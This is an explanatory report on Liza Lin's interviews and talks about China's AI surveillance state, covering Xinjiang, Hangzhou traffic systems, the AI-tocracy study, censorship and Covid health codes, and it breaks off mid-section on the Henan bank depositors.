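# Liza Lin's interviews and talks on AI, surveillance and authoritarian power

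## Liza Lin, the book and the record of her interviews

Liza Lin is a reporter for The Wall Street Journal who covers Chinese technology from Singapore. With Josh Chin, deputy chief of the newspaper's China bureau, she wrote *Surveillance State: Inside China's Quest to Launch a New Era of Social Control*, which St. Martin's Press published in September 2022. The book describes how the Chinese Communist Party collects data on the people it governs through street cameras, phones and payment apps, and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to search the data for signs of trouble before it breaks out. Much of the book is about Xinjiang and Hangzhou. In Xinjiang, in the far north-west, the authorities used the technology to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people, for internment. In Hangzhou, a rich city near Shanghai, officials used similar equipment to manage traffic, which many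 residents welcomed.

Since the book was published, Lin and Chin have discussed it in podcasts, panels and printed interviews. Hosts usually ask whether AI makes authoritarian rule stronger, why so many Chinese citizens accept the cameras, and whether anything can hold the system back. Lin answers as a business reporter, and it helps to distinguish what she saw herself from what she read in documents and what she learned from Chin.

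### The reporting behind the book

Lin is from Singapore and speaks fluent Mandarin. She spent nine years at Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Television, according to Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance* (2023), a podcast interview with both authors. She did that work in Singapore and China, according to the biography in CAIDP's *Len Kennedy with Liza Lin & Josh Chin* (2022), a conversation hosted by an AI policy group. She then joined the Journal in Shanghai, where she covered subjects from venture capital to AI. In September 2022 ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, wrote that she had covered the region for almost fifteen years, eight of them in Shanghai. By then she had been back in Singapore since shortly before the Covid pandemic.

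She shared in the Journal's 2018 Gerald Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism, and was on the team named a Pulitzer finalist in 2021 for its coverage of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. She has continued to cover technology since then. Hoover Institution press lists for April and May 2025 include two articles she wrote with Raffaele Huang. The article in the April list is about the contest over semiconductors, and the one in the May list is about Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia.

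The Loeb Award was for a 2017 series on Chinese surveillance, and the book grew out of that series. Lin was covering start-ups and tracking where investors' money went, she told Barboza (2022) in *Josh Chin & Liza Lin on How China Developed its ‘All-Seeing’ Surveillance*. Much of it was going into facial recognition, software that identifies a person by matching a camera image of the face against stored photographs. SenseTime, one of the companies raising funds, invited the reporters to its office, where employees scanned their faces to get in. Inside, a wall-sized screen showed the street outside, and software drew a box around every pedestrian, car and bicycle and labelled it, down to a red shirt or the make and model of a Toyota. SenseTime's staff first said that social media companies bought the technology, then that its biggest use was by the police, who were catching suspects with it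 in cities such as Chongqing and Hangzhou. Lin recalled that the reporters then saw a much bigger story.

Chin told Gaslit Nation that in those months the start-ups talked openly about the camera systems they were installing for the police, because they had impressive products and wanted investors. They stopped talking openly after the first few articles. The reporters' early view of these companies therefore came partly from sales demonstrations, which a company raising money has an incentive to make impressive.

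The series turned to Xinjiang later in 2017, after an editor in Hong Kong heard from a friend about iris scanners at Xinjiang's checkpoints. Chin and a videographer rented a car and drove in from neighbouring Gansu province because they expected surveillance at the airport to detect them. BuzzFeed's Megha Rajagopalan published her account before the Journal published its own, as Chin readily acknowledges.

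Lin and Chin divided the writing of the book by subject. They explained the split to Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica podcast, in an episode transcribed in The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*. Chin took Xinjiang, Uganda, New York, the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen and most of the elite politics. Lin took Hangzhou and the Chinese and American technology companies. They shared some chapters, including those on privacy and on the panopticon, the idea that people who might be watched at any moment start to police themselves. Lin said that Chin covered the more sinister side of surveillance, while she covered the alluring side and the corporate supply chains, since she had "always been a corporate reporter".

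Lin draws on her own reporting when she talks about Hangzhou's streets or Nvidia's customers, but mostly relays Chin's when she talks about Uganda. It is less clear whose reporting she draws on for Xinjiang. She told Chan (2022), in *The State of Surveillance in China*, that "we" had made several trips there, which could mean the two authors or the Journal's wider team, but the trips that the published transcripts describe in any detail are Chin's. This division of reporting also affects her answers, and someone who read only Lin's half of the interviews would get a milder picture of Chinese surveillance than the book gives.

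Chin and Lin said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022) that in Hangzhou they got into the command centre of a camera system that monitors the streets for litter and unlicensed vendors. Their book opens and closes with Tahir Hamut, a Uyghur poet and filmmaker who escaped to the United States in 2017 and at first did not want the Journal to use his name. Lin explained to Chan how they checked his story. Trips to Xinjiang confirmed details such as the look of his neighbourhood. For much of the rest they had only Hamut and his family, so they interviewed them all repeatedly and kept what everyone consistently agreed on. That is a sensible rule, though relatives who have lived through the same events and discussed them can agree on a mistake. Hamut had also brought out a copy of the paper form on which police recorded Uyghurs' prayer habits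 and contacts abroad, which is firmer evidence.

Lin's most distinctive source was the purchasing contract. Nobody in China would talk openly about which foreign companies supplied the police, so she and Chin read hundreds of government contracts and found requests for American chips and hard drives by brand. These contracts are hard to dismiss because the buyers wrote them for a practical purpose, without a foreign reader in mind. However, they record what an agency wanted to buy and don't show whether the system worked. The same limit applies to the documents in which Chinese police ask for software that recognises people by their walk or ethnicity, which Lin and Chin describe in *Josh Chin and Liza Lin on China's Domestic Surveillance* (Tiezzi, 2023).

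Chinese state media reported that a facial recognition system in a Hangzhou housing compound was finding lost children and elderly people with dementia. Lin spent a day there asking residents whether they knew a family it had helped. In the management office, a promotional video about the rescue of a lost child was playing on a loop, and the woman at the counter said she had acted in it. The authors use the term "Potemkin AI", after the sham villages of Russian legend, for surveillance abilities that officials exaggerate or stage so that people believe someone is watching them.

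In early 2020, after protesting for some time about the headline on an opinion column, the Chinese government expelled Chin and two Journal colleagues, news reporters who had nothing to do with the column. Chin had five days to leave, and he stayed away from Chinese friends in case a visit put them at risk. Lin was already in Singapore, so they finished the book from outside China. To reach people in the country, they avoided chat apps that they knew the authorities watched closely and sometimes telephoned instead, because Lin thought automated monitoring handled speech less well than text and images. But NüVoices' *A Conversation with Liza Lin on Digital Surveillance in China* (2023) mentions conversations on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, that cut off when voice recognition picked up too many sensitive terms. Chin and Lin's account of public feeling during the pandemic therefore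 relies heavily on remote conversations with people who had reason to be careful.

### Terms, and the system in Xinjiang

Chin explained the book's title in CBS News' *China's buildup of the surveillance state*, defining a surveillance state as one whose way of governing cannot be separated from advanced surveillance technology. He added that every state has gathered information about its people since Roman officials conducted surveys for taxation and the draft, so the definition depends on how much a government relies on the technology. Lin uses the phrase more loosely. She told Barboza in 2022 that surveillance across China was all-seeing "in a retrospective sense", meaning the authorities could easily retrace the steps of someone who had done wrong. In early 2023 she said on NüVoices that she would once have called Xinjiang the perfect surveillance state and could now apply the term to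 all of China.

The Covid health code was a colour-coded phone pass that determined where a person could go, and it did much to change the authors' view. Predictive policing uses collected data to rate who may commit an offence or pose a threat. Lin told Barboza that there was a lot of it in Xinjiang, but that she did not think it was uniform elsewhere. A safe city system is a package of networked cameras, software and a command centre that companies sell to police forces and city governments. Two legal terms also recur. The Personal Information Protection Law is China's 2021 privacy law, which places strict rules on companies but has broad exceptions for state security. The Entity List is an American trade blacklist, and suppliers need a US government licence to sell certain technology to companies on it.

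The authorities began to roll out the Xinjiang system on a large scale around 2017. They covered the region with cameras, microphones, security gates and other sensors, Chin told CBS News, and some of the devices can recognise faces or voices themselves. People also do much of the collecting. Guards staff the checkpoints where Uyghurs scan their faces and identity cards, and civil servants gather information in the countryside, according to the joint answers in China Leadership Monitor. All the data goes into a central platform, which police run with the help of a state-owned military contractor. Chin and Lin told Tiezzi that the platform was originally used to track enemy fighters for the Chinese army. It sorts people by how much of a threat the Party considers them. One version that the reporters examined rated people as safe, average or unsafe, and buying petrol too often, keeping a digital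 Koran or having the wrong friends could count against them. For a long time the authorities sent people rated unsafe to internment camps for political indoctrination, without legal process. In 2019, by Chin's account, they began to release some detainees and close some camps. Lin has spoken of a million people who could be interned "because an algorithm said" they might be dangerous. That goes further than the evidence, since Chin concedes that outsiders do not know how the platform calculates its ratings, and officials and guards were involved throughout the process.

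### The interviews

The authors launched the book in New York, at the event recorded in Asia Society's *Surveillance State* (2022), and four days later in Washington, at Carnegie Endowment's *Book Launch* (2022). They also spoke online with the New Yorker writer Jiayang Fan for Commonwealth Club's *Josh Chin and Liza Lin*. Podcasts followed, including The Intercept's *Inside the Chinese Government's Growing Surveillance State* and Analyse Asia's *Surveillance State with Liza Lin*, which featured Lin without Chin. Four more conversations are undated: CSIS's *Surveillance State*, KQED's *Surveillance State*, one on the New Books Network and one with Lin alone on Keen On America.

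Lin's detailed answers about surveillance all date from the year or so after the book came out. From 2024 her subject shifts to the technology split between China and the West. She discussed how China is replacing American products in The Spectator's *How China is quietly cutting out American tech*, and how Western companies are moving away from China in The Wall Street Journal's *How Western Tech Companies Are Avoiding China*. In the Journal's *China’s Huawei Develops New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia* (2025), she said that Huawei's Ascend 910D chip was at an early stage of development but showed the resilience of the Chinese semiconductor industry.

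| Date | Outlet and host | Format | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Sept 2022 | Asia Society with ChinaFile; Orville Schell, Jessica Batke | Launch, New York | No; video |
| 12 Sept 2022 | Carnegie Endowment; Steven Feldstein | Launch, Washington and online | No |
| About Sept 2022 | The China Project (Sinica); Kaiser Kuo | Podcast | Yes |
| 25 Sept 2022 | Barboza, The Wire China | Interview | Yes, lightly edited |
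| 5 Oct 2022 | The Intercept (Intercepted); Mara Hvistendahl | Podcast | Promised, not posted |
| 7 Oct 2022 | Analyse Asia; Bernard Leong | Podcast, Lin alone | No; questions and one quotation |
| 13 Oct 2022 | CAIDP; Len Kennedy | Recorded conversation | No |
| 30 Nov 2022 | Chan, China Media Project | Interview | Full text, answers credited |
| 1 Dec 2022 | China Leadership Monitor | Written interview | Full text, joint answers |
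| 4 Jan 2023 | CBS News (Intelligence Matters); Michael Morell | Podcast | Yes |
| 8 Feb 2023 | NüVoices; with Rui Zhong | Podcast, without Chin | No; one quotation |
| March 2023 | Tiezzi, The Diplomat | Written interview | Full text, answers not credited |
| Aug 2023 | Gaslit Nation; Andrea Chalupa | Podcast | Yes |
| Spring 2024 | The Spectator (Chinese Whispers); Cindy Yu | Podcast, without Chin | No; summary |
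| 19 Feb 2025 | The Wall Street Journal (Tech News Briefing); Julie Chang | Podcast, without Chin | Episode notes |
| 28 Apr 2025 | The Wall Street Journal (What's News); Luke Vargas | Podcast, without Chin | Episode notes |
| Undated | Commonwealth Club; Jiayang Fan | Online event | No |

Publication dates don't always show when the interviews took place. Barboza spoke to the authors before the book came out on 6 September 2022, but the interview appeared on the 25th. Chan and China Leadership Monitor published their discussions just after large protests against Covid controls had broken out in late November, yet in both the authors discuss a one-person protest in Beijing in October and show no knowledge of the larger ones. In the interview that CBS News released on 4 January 2023, they do take the larger protests into account.

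The transcripts also contain errors, and a few could seriously mislead readers. In the Barboza interview, Lin puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at "about half a million". That is too low by a factor of several hundred, though half a billion would fit what she said elsewhere. She told The China Project more than 400 million and CBS News about 400 million, and Chin gave the same order of magnitude on Gaslit Nation. The transcripts also give three dates for SenseTime's stock market listing. Lin said in 2022 that it happened "last year", which is correct, but a photo caption in the same interview gives December 2022 and the CBS News transcript gives 2020. The CBS News transcript also turns the name of Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, into "during the seventies", which makes it look as if Chin were describing elections of fifty years ago. Smaller errors are easier to spot, such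 as "Northtown Networks" for the Canadian company Nortel and "hot drives" for hard drives in The China Project.

Mistakes about who was speaking are harder to catch. In its highlights, CBS News credits Chin with a passage on how Silicon Valley money and components helped to build Chinese surveillance. The full transcript attributes it to Lin, and is almost certainly right, because the subject belongs to her part of the book. In the interview with Tiezzi, a reply on whether TikTok's users should fear Chinese spying includes a sentence that begins "I believe", but nothing indicates whether Lin or Chin was speaking.

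## Hangzhou and Xinjiang: whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Lin believes that AI strengthens the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and she makes the case by comparing Xinjiang with rich cities on the east coast. She told Barboza that state surveillance can be seductive or terrifying, depending on who and where you are. In Xinjiang the party uses cameras and software to pick out Uyghurs for detention. In the eastern cities, where most people belong to China's Han majority, the authorities use the same systems, often from the same manufacturers, to run the city more efficiently, she told CBS News. Police there use facial recognition to find fugitives and drug dealers and to monitor people recently released from prison, while sensors that count cars help crews reach accidents faster.

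She thinks both uses serve the party. She told CBS News that China lacks the democratic institutions of developed Western countries, and that the party hopes to create "an alternative model to what democracy could offer" by using data to spot threats to its rule early. On Analyse Asia she said the data was meant to make the government "more nimble and more reactive to the demands of its citizens", as well as to stop terrorists before they act. Chin told Gaslit Nation that the party had borrowed the method from companies such as Google and Amazon, which collect data on people's behaviour to predict what they will do next. In their joint answers to China Leadership Monitor, he and Lin said that making life safer and more convenient could give the party a new source of legitimacy as economic growth slows.

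Data can replace only part of what an election or a free press does. A traffic sensor lets officials know that a road is jammed, but it gives residents no way to remove an official who ignores the jam. Chin told Gaslit Nation that Chinese cities often demolish old housing and pay the owners less than the market rate. When some of those owners, who had been living comfortably, petition and protest, the authorities use the systems that made their lives easier against them. The seductive and terrifying sides of surveillance can therefore exist in the same city, and a resident who has experienced only the first can face the second within weeks.

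### What the cameras did for Hangzhou

Lin's main example of a benefit is Hangzhou's traffic. She told The China Project that the city combines video from junction cameras with GPS data from cars. Software keeps the lights green longer where peak traffic is heavy, and it alerts the traffic police to accidents so they can clear the road. She told CBS News that before this, a driver could spend 40 minutes moving about a mile. Hangzhou then went from the fifth most congested city in China to the 57th in a couple of years.

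Lin blamed Hangzhou's traffic jams on population growth, but her numbers look wrong. She told The China Project that the city's population had tripled in ten years, from 3.6 million to almost 11 million in 2020, while the road network stayed the same. China's national censuses counted about 8.7 million people in Hangzhou in 2010 and about 11.9 million in 2020, a rise of a little over a third. Her lower figure may have covered only the central districts. Growth of a third still puts pressure on the roads, but far less than a tripling would.

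The fall from fifth to 57th is harder to judge. Hangzhou would also drop in a ranking if other cities got worse, and Lin did not name the ranking. She told CBS News that the city had been fifth "two or three years ago", which would place much of the improvement during the pandemic, when people travelled less, but she told The China Project that the bad jams were in 2016 and 2017. Other changes could also explain the improvement. Lin called the subway of those years "very immature", and Hangzhou opened many new lines before it hosted the Asian Games in 2023. The city had also limited new car registrations since 2014. The traffic lights may well have helped, but measuring how much would require comparing junctions that had the system with similar ones that did not, and Lin cites no such comparison.

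The story Lin finds most striking is about a woman who fell into a river on the outskirts of the city. After passers-by pulled her out, the ambulance driver switched on a device linked to the traffic system. Cameras recognised the ambulance's licence plate and the lights turned green all the way to the hospital, which halved the journey time. Lin heard this from the woman's son, though nobody can know exactly how long the journey would have taken without the system.

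There are firmer numbers for City Eye, the camera system whose command centre Chin and Lin visited. The local commander of the *chengguan*, the officers who enforce city rules on the streets, told them that in six months his foot patrols had found 2,600 possible violations, while the AI, which works around the clock, had flagged 19,000. He said he still kept staff watching the screens only because he would have felt bad about firing them. Chin and Lin do not report how many of the flagged cases were false alarms or whether the streets became any cleaner.

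Software can provide these services, such as counting cars, spotting litter and clearing the way for ambulances, without identifying anyone on the street. This weakens the idea that residents must accept police surveillance in return for smoother traffic, though in practice Hangzhou's government has combined the two. The University of Oxford's *China*, an online guide to AI in criminal justice, describes Hangzhou as a hotspot of predictive policing. Since 2016 the authorities there have been building a system to find hidden security risks, first tested at that year's G20 summit in the city. Security forces could use a person's national ID number to look up medical records, deliveries, hotel stays and travel companions. By late 2019 the "Police Cloud" behind the system held more than 600 categories of data. Lin mentions police work in Hangzhou, but mainly the pursuit of criminals whom most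 residents would want caught, so her account of the city makes it look more harmless than it is.

### Potemkin AI and the limits of the system

Lin has good reason to be wary of official success stories. Staff at the Hangzhou housing compound had acted out the lost-child video to show residents the benefits of facial recognition. She told The China Project that a couple of times the reporters also visited a place state media had written about, and found that the story was half true or that there was no evidence for it. Lin said she and Chin had been "completely duped" at the start.

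They told China Leadership Monitor that surveillance in China is at least as much about propaganda as about technology, the broader conclusion behind their term Potemkin AI. People who hear often enough that the state can see everything begin to feel watched and change their behaviour to suit the party, even where the cameras do not work as advertised. Chin told The China Project that he had felt something similar. Living in China had left him with a constant low-level paranoia, which he noticed only when it lifted as he landed in Tokyo after his expulsion. He also told Barboza that police once surrounded his car in the Xinjiang desert and said that cameras had picked him up. In other cases he could not tell whether the police had tapped a source's phone or a neighbour had informed on them.

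The idea is plausible, but the staged video is weak evidence for it. The video advertised a helpful service, so it shows that the authorities were trying to make surveillance popular, but not that residents behaved differently out of fear. When asked whether ordinary Chinese people believe they are thoroughly watched, Lin said she was "pretty sure" they had no idea how much of the system was propaganda. Her answer is about what people believe, and she and Chin offer little evidence of how those beliefs affect behavior. Chin's experience is more relevant, but few people in China have as much reason to expect surveillance as a foreign reporter.

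The authors also concede that the system has limits. They told China Leadership Monitor that AI has shifted human labour more than it has removed it, because somebody has to collect, label and enter the data. People are often the weak link, and the authors mention a guard who falls asleep at a checkpoint and a police employee who sells surveillance data on the black market. Lin told Barboza that all of China's cameras recorded video, but not all of them had AI. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, from the newsletter netaskari, reports that provincial police bureaus kept notoriously fragmented records and that a major effort to join them up began only in 2017. According to the University of Oxford guide, police use one of the main facial recognition platforms to look for particular people because they lack the computing power to run it on everyone.

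### Seeing the past and predicting the future

Lin seems to have changed her mind about how complete surveillance is outside Xinjiang. In September 2022 she said the system was all-seeing only in retrospect. After someone does something wrong, the authorities can go back through video and purchase records to work out who it was and where they went. Prediction is harder because the software has to single out someone who has not yet done anything, and she did not think police outside Xinjiang used it uniformly. In February 2023 she told NüVoices that "the perfect surveillance state", a term she would have reserved for Xinjiang in 2017 or 2018, now fitted all of China.

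The pandemic came between the two periods she was comparing. Before it, police outside Xinjiang intensively tracked only certain groups, such as criminal suspects and dissidents, and the health codes then extended tracking to almost everyone. Her later statement is therefore reasonable if it refers to how many people the state tracks, but it goes too far if it refers to prediction. Health codes rated people on where they had already been, and police looking for protesters in late 2022 used phone signals to work out who had been nearby, so both relied on past movements. In December 2022, two months before the NüVoices episode, Lin and Chin had written that Han Chinese still did not face the same intensity of tracking as Uyghurs, or the same forecasts about their future. Chin told Gaslit Nation in August 2023 that Xinjiang was the one place where the authorities had essentially been punishing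 people before they did anything.

Lin's more careful 2022 wording therefore fits the evidence better. The system it describes could do much to keep the party in power, because a government that can reliably find people after they protest may not need to predict who will.

### A statistical test

Interviews cannot settle whether the technology reduces unrest. Beraja, Kao and two other economists tried to measure this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They then matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. This gave them 28,023 purchases by public security agencies, a category in which they included the police, border control and some "smart city" offices. They compared prefectures,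 the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

The economists first found that unrest leads the authorities to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values typically vary), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it. Local conditions such as a weak economy might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

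It was harder to find out whether the purchases then reduce unrest. Agencies buy more AI where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists instead looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest, and asked whether places that already had a lot of AI reacted less. In simplified form, their model was:

Unrest = a × (AI already bought) + b × (weather that favours unrest) + c × (AI already bought × weather that favours unrest)

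They also adjusted for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes over time that affected the whole country. If AI helps to suppress unrest, *c* should be negative. Their estimate of *b* was about 0.92 and of *c* about −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. That result is only on the border of statistical significance, though it becomes somewhat firmer when they add controls for population, local income and government revenue. Beraja and colleagues ran the same test on other things that might explain the pattern:

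| Present in the prefecture beforehand | Estimated change in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by public security agencies | −0.23, about a quarter |
| The same, combined with surveillance cameras | −0.57, more than half |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | −0.04, not statistically significant |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.01, not statistically significant |

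AI purchases by bodies such as public hospitals and schools were not associated with less unrest, although they should have been if buying AI were merely a sign of a rich or well-run local government. High-resolution cameras without AI did not effectively suppress unrest either. This counts against the Potemkin argument, because cameras are the most visible reminder that someone may be watching. If belief alone kept people at home, one would expect the cameras to have had some effect by themselves. The result does not rule the argument out, because local officials may have publicised their new AI, and the economists could not separate people whom the police caught from people who stayed away out of fear.

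The study supports Lin's view that AI helps the party to keep control, but the effect it measures is narrow. Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Although the weather was close to random, the AI purchases were not, so prefectures that bought a lot of AI may have differed from others in ways the tests missed. News reports also leave out some protests. The economists argue that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Still, if the police became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would look as if they had prevented them. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it mostly tests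 the effect of AI in the rest of China. The study does not test Lin's argument about the technology's benefits, that people support the party more because their traffic moves.

Within two years of winning their first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, some of them for commercial customers. Unrest thus led to AI purchases, which helped the industry develop more AI.

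### Policing and censorship since the book

The contract data end in 2019, before Chinese police began to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement* that the government called for AI to spread throughout policing at a national police conference in 2024. According to the University of Oxford guide, police in Yunnan province have used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to forecast where crime is likely, such as thefts around a shopping district during a holiday, and then sent more patrols there. Police in Hubei feed citizens' complaints and old case files into AI models to look for hidden risks. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as an incident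 starts to develop and, if it misses one, reviews the recordings to improve. Over the previous year, institutions across China proposed similar systems that would use data from street cameras, social media posts and social services reports.

Predictive policing has therefore become more common outside Xinjiang since Lin spoke to Barboza. But Xinjiang was exceptional because it rated each resident, which is much more intrusive than forecasting that thefts will rise near some shops. It is also unclear how well the new systems work. Patents only describe what a system is meant to do, and most of the success stories come from the police. In Kunshan, near Shanghai, for instance, the officer who credited an AI unit with helping to solve 609 telecoms fraud cases was in charge of the work, as was the person who gave the number for City Eye.

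Censorship is the other area where AI has spread. Tencent, which runs WeChat, uses text recognition to check users' messages, Lin told Gaslit Nation. If someone uses certain sensitive terms in quick succession, the message appears as sent on their phone but never arrives. The same happens with files, including a Journal article about Xi Jinping's growing power that someone once tried to send Lin. She calls this AI surveillance, and it may well be, but a simple list of banned words could stop many messages in the same way, and users cannot see which method Tencent is using.

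*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a very similar case. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality, and the message stayed on his computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the phrase and got the same result. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator. His essay, published by the Carnegie Endowment, draws on other people's research.

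Law's main point is what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". A censorship model learns from examples of forbidden speech. The more a government punishes such speech, the fewer examples people produce, and the remaining critics switch to puns and code words that the model has not seen. Posts from foreign platforms do not help much, because people there write about Chinese politics differently. Law cites the protesters of 2022 who held up blank sheets of paper, and says the government can be slow to react to a form of dissent it has not met before. This is a real weakness, but it may not help critics for long, since censors can add a new code word to their lists once they notice it.

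For now the companies still employ people to catch what the software misses. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. But from more than 100 job advertisements for content censors, they concluded that the system still depends on human judgement about politics and culture, though they expect better technology to reduce that need. They also found that the gap between Xinjiang and cities like Hangzhou persists in the newest AI. Commercial models are not good enough at Uyghur or Tibetan to monitor what people say in those languages. Companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers, so the state is paying for models that can do this monitoring.

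It is unclear whether any of this makes control cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion, and says nobody knows whether AI has brought the cost down much. In Hangzhou, the City Eye commander was still paying people to watch his screens. But Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

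## The Covid health codes: public acceptance of surveillance and resistance to it

Lin found that most people in China put up with surveillance until 2022. She thinks this is because they became aware of privacy as an issue later than people in the West, not because they care less about it. Nobody likes to be watched, she told The China Project. American lawyers were arguing for a right to privacy in the 1890s, whereas many Chinese people have come to the idea only in the last couple of decades. Chin added that the official Xinhua dictionary had no entry for *yinsi*, the word for privacy, until the 1990s.

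Lin also said that the people who value their privacy most live in the largest cities, and that about half the population lives elsewhere. People who worry about food or their next pay cheque, she said, have little time to think about data.

Censorship also keeps awareness low. In 2022 a seller on the dark web offered personal data on about a billion people from an unsecured Shanghai police database. Lin said the state press did not report it, although state television had readily covered leaks of taxi journeys, online purchases and WeChat contacts from private companies. She also found people outside Xinjiang "pretty much oblivious" to what was happening there, because the authorities block most foreign reporting.

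Most people Lin spoke to assumed that they had nothing to fear if they did nothing wrong. Chin told Gaslit Nation that this attitude exists outside China too, and that he had heard an American man tell his wife the same thing in a security queue at a New York airport. Lin told Chan that some people in China might even find rule by algorithm comforting, because local officials are so often corrupt or capricious.

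These explanations describe different attitudes. Lin told Gaslit Nation that most people felt "very resigned" to being watched, but she and Chin wrote in their joint answers to Tiezzi that many saw real benefits, such as better public order and cleaner pavements. Chin told Barboza that outside Xinjiang it was at first hard to find anyone with much of an opinion. People who are resigned, satisfied or indifferent won't resist the cameras, but they may react very differently from one another once surveillance starts to hurt them.

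### Why the anger falls on companies

Chin at first assumed that privacy mattered little in China, but Qihoo, an internet company, made him reconsider. Qihoo sold cheap home security cameras and ran a website that streamed their footage. The default setting was public, so thousands of people were broadcasting their shops, yoga studios and apartment buildings, some without knowing it. The artist Xu Bing downloaded the footage in bulk and made a feature film from it. Chin took this as proof that people did not mind. Then a woman posted an attack on Qihoo that described, among other things, cameras showing young girls in dance classes. The post caused such an outcry that Qihoo shut the site down.

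Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, provoked a similar reaction with a public remark about privacy in 2018. Chin told CBS News that Li had said Chinese customers did not care what companies did with their data. Kaiser Kuo, who used to work at Baidu, remembers Li saying, more mildly, that Chinese people were generally willing to trade privacy for convenience. Kuo's version is closer to what Li said.

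Although the government could have censored these arguments, Chin said, state media joined in and criticised the companies, which put the party on the public's side and made privacy a question of what businesses do. This may also explain why Chin and Lin met so little criticism of state surveillance, since a newspaper reader in Shanghai could follow a long public argument about Baidu's use of data without ever seeing one about the police.

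The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, turned this division into legal duties. Lin thinks the party passed it because people were angry about rampant leaks by banks, telecoms companies and internet firms, and even a government that holds no elections has to avoid riots. The law restricts practices such as estate agents scanning the faces of showroom visitors. A company that seriously breaks it can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

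The law also imposes duties on state bodies, and Lin credits it with making them take data security more seriously. But they do not have to tell people about data collection if that would interfere with their work, and if they break the rules, the usual remedy is an order from a higher office or discipline for the staff responsible. Security agencies can still get the data they want, and Lin told The China Project that the authorities were "having their cake and eating it".

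China added two sets of rules in 2025, one on cameras in public places, effective 1 April, and one on facial recognition, effective 1 June. The camera rules ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, toilets and changing rooms, and require signs where cameras are allowed. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, and the police and state security agencies can obtain it for their work. Under the facial recognition rules, an organisation may no longer make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, and anyone storing the facial data of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

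This is a real improvement for residents of a housing compound with a face scanner at the gate, since the managers must offer them another way in. It does much less for someone the police are looking for. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, was one of the two bodies that issued the facial recognition rules, and neither set of rules gives an outside court or regulator the power to approve police searches in advance.

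### How a phone's location became a colour

The health codes brought state surveillance into the daily lives of people who had hardly noticed it before. Lin told Gaslit Nation that the authorities tracked the location of people's phones and compared it with a list of Covid hotspots. Someone who had been in a hotspot during the previous two weeks could get a red code, which meant staying at home or going into quarantine. People had to show the code to enter a shopping centre or take the subway, so a red code shut them out of most of public life. Lin calls this "big data-style surveillance" and says it was not specifically AI.

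In September 2022 Lin told Barboza that Covid had been "a victory for the Chinese surveillance state". China had recorded about one death per 100,000 people, against 315 in the United States. Most people the authors interviewed were willing to give up some privacy for safety and a fairly normal life. In China Leadership Monitor the authors wrote that in November 2020 Xi was confident enough to propose that other countries adopt China's system of digital health certificates.

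China kept deaths very low in those years, but Lin's comparison cannot show how much the tracking contributed, because the country also closed its borders, tested people on a huge scale and locked down whole cities. Her figures also predate the lifting of most controls. The government reported nearly 60,000 deaths in hospitals in the five weeks after that, and outside estimates of the total are far higher.

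Lin explained that the system then failed because the Omicron variant spread too fast for contact tracing. Tracing works while there are few chains of infection, because officials can find the people a patient has met and isolate them before they infect others. With Omicron, a patient's contacts had already passed on the virus by the time the test came back positive, and the list of people to isolate grew until it covered whole districts. The authorities could no longer use tracking to single out the people who posed a risk, so they confined everyone.

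Chinese authorities then used the technology to enforce the lockdowns. Lin and Chin told Tiezzi that drones watched apartment compounds for people who stepped outside, and buzzers alerted officials when residents opened their doors too wide. In Shanghai, many people could not get enough food. Chin told Barboza that residents there had certainly come to see state surveillance differently, but that the party could be confident of keeping even a city of that size locked down.

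The Covid control system needed a great many people to enforce it. Marketplace's *China extends zero COVID surveillance methods to protests* (2022) describes railway staff and security guards who could send people to quarantine, and neighbourhood committees that could cut off a household's food deliveries. The programme's correspondent concluded that the system worked mainly because of the people enforcing it at every level.

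### The bank depositors in Henan

Lin's best example of abuse comes from Henan province in central China. On 18 April 2022, four small banks there shut down online withdrawals, and they later stopped withdrawals at the counter. Hundreds of people travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings. In June, many depositors found their health codes had turned red.

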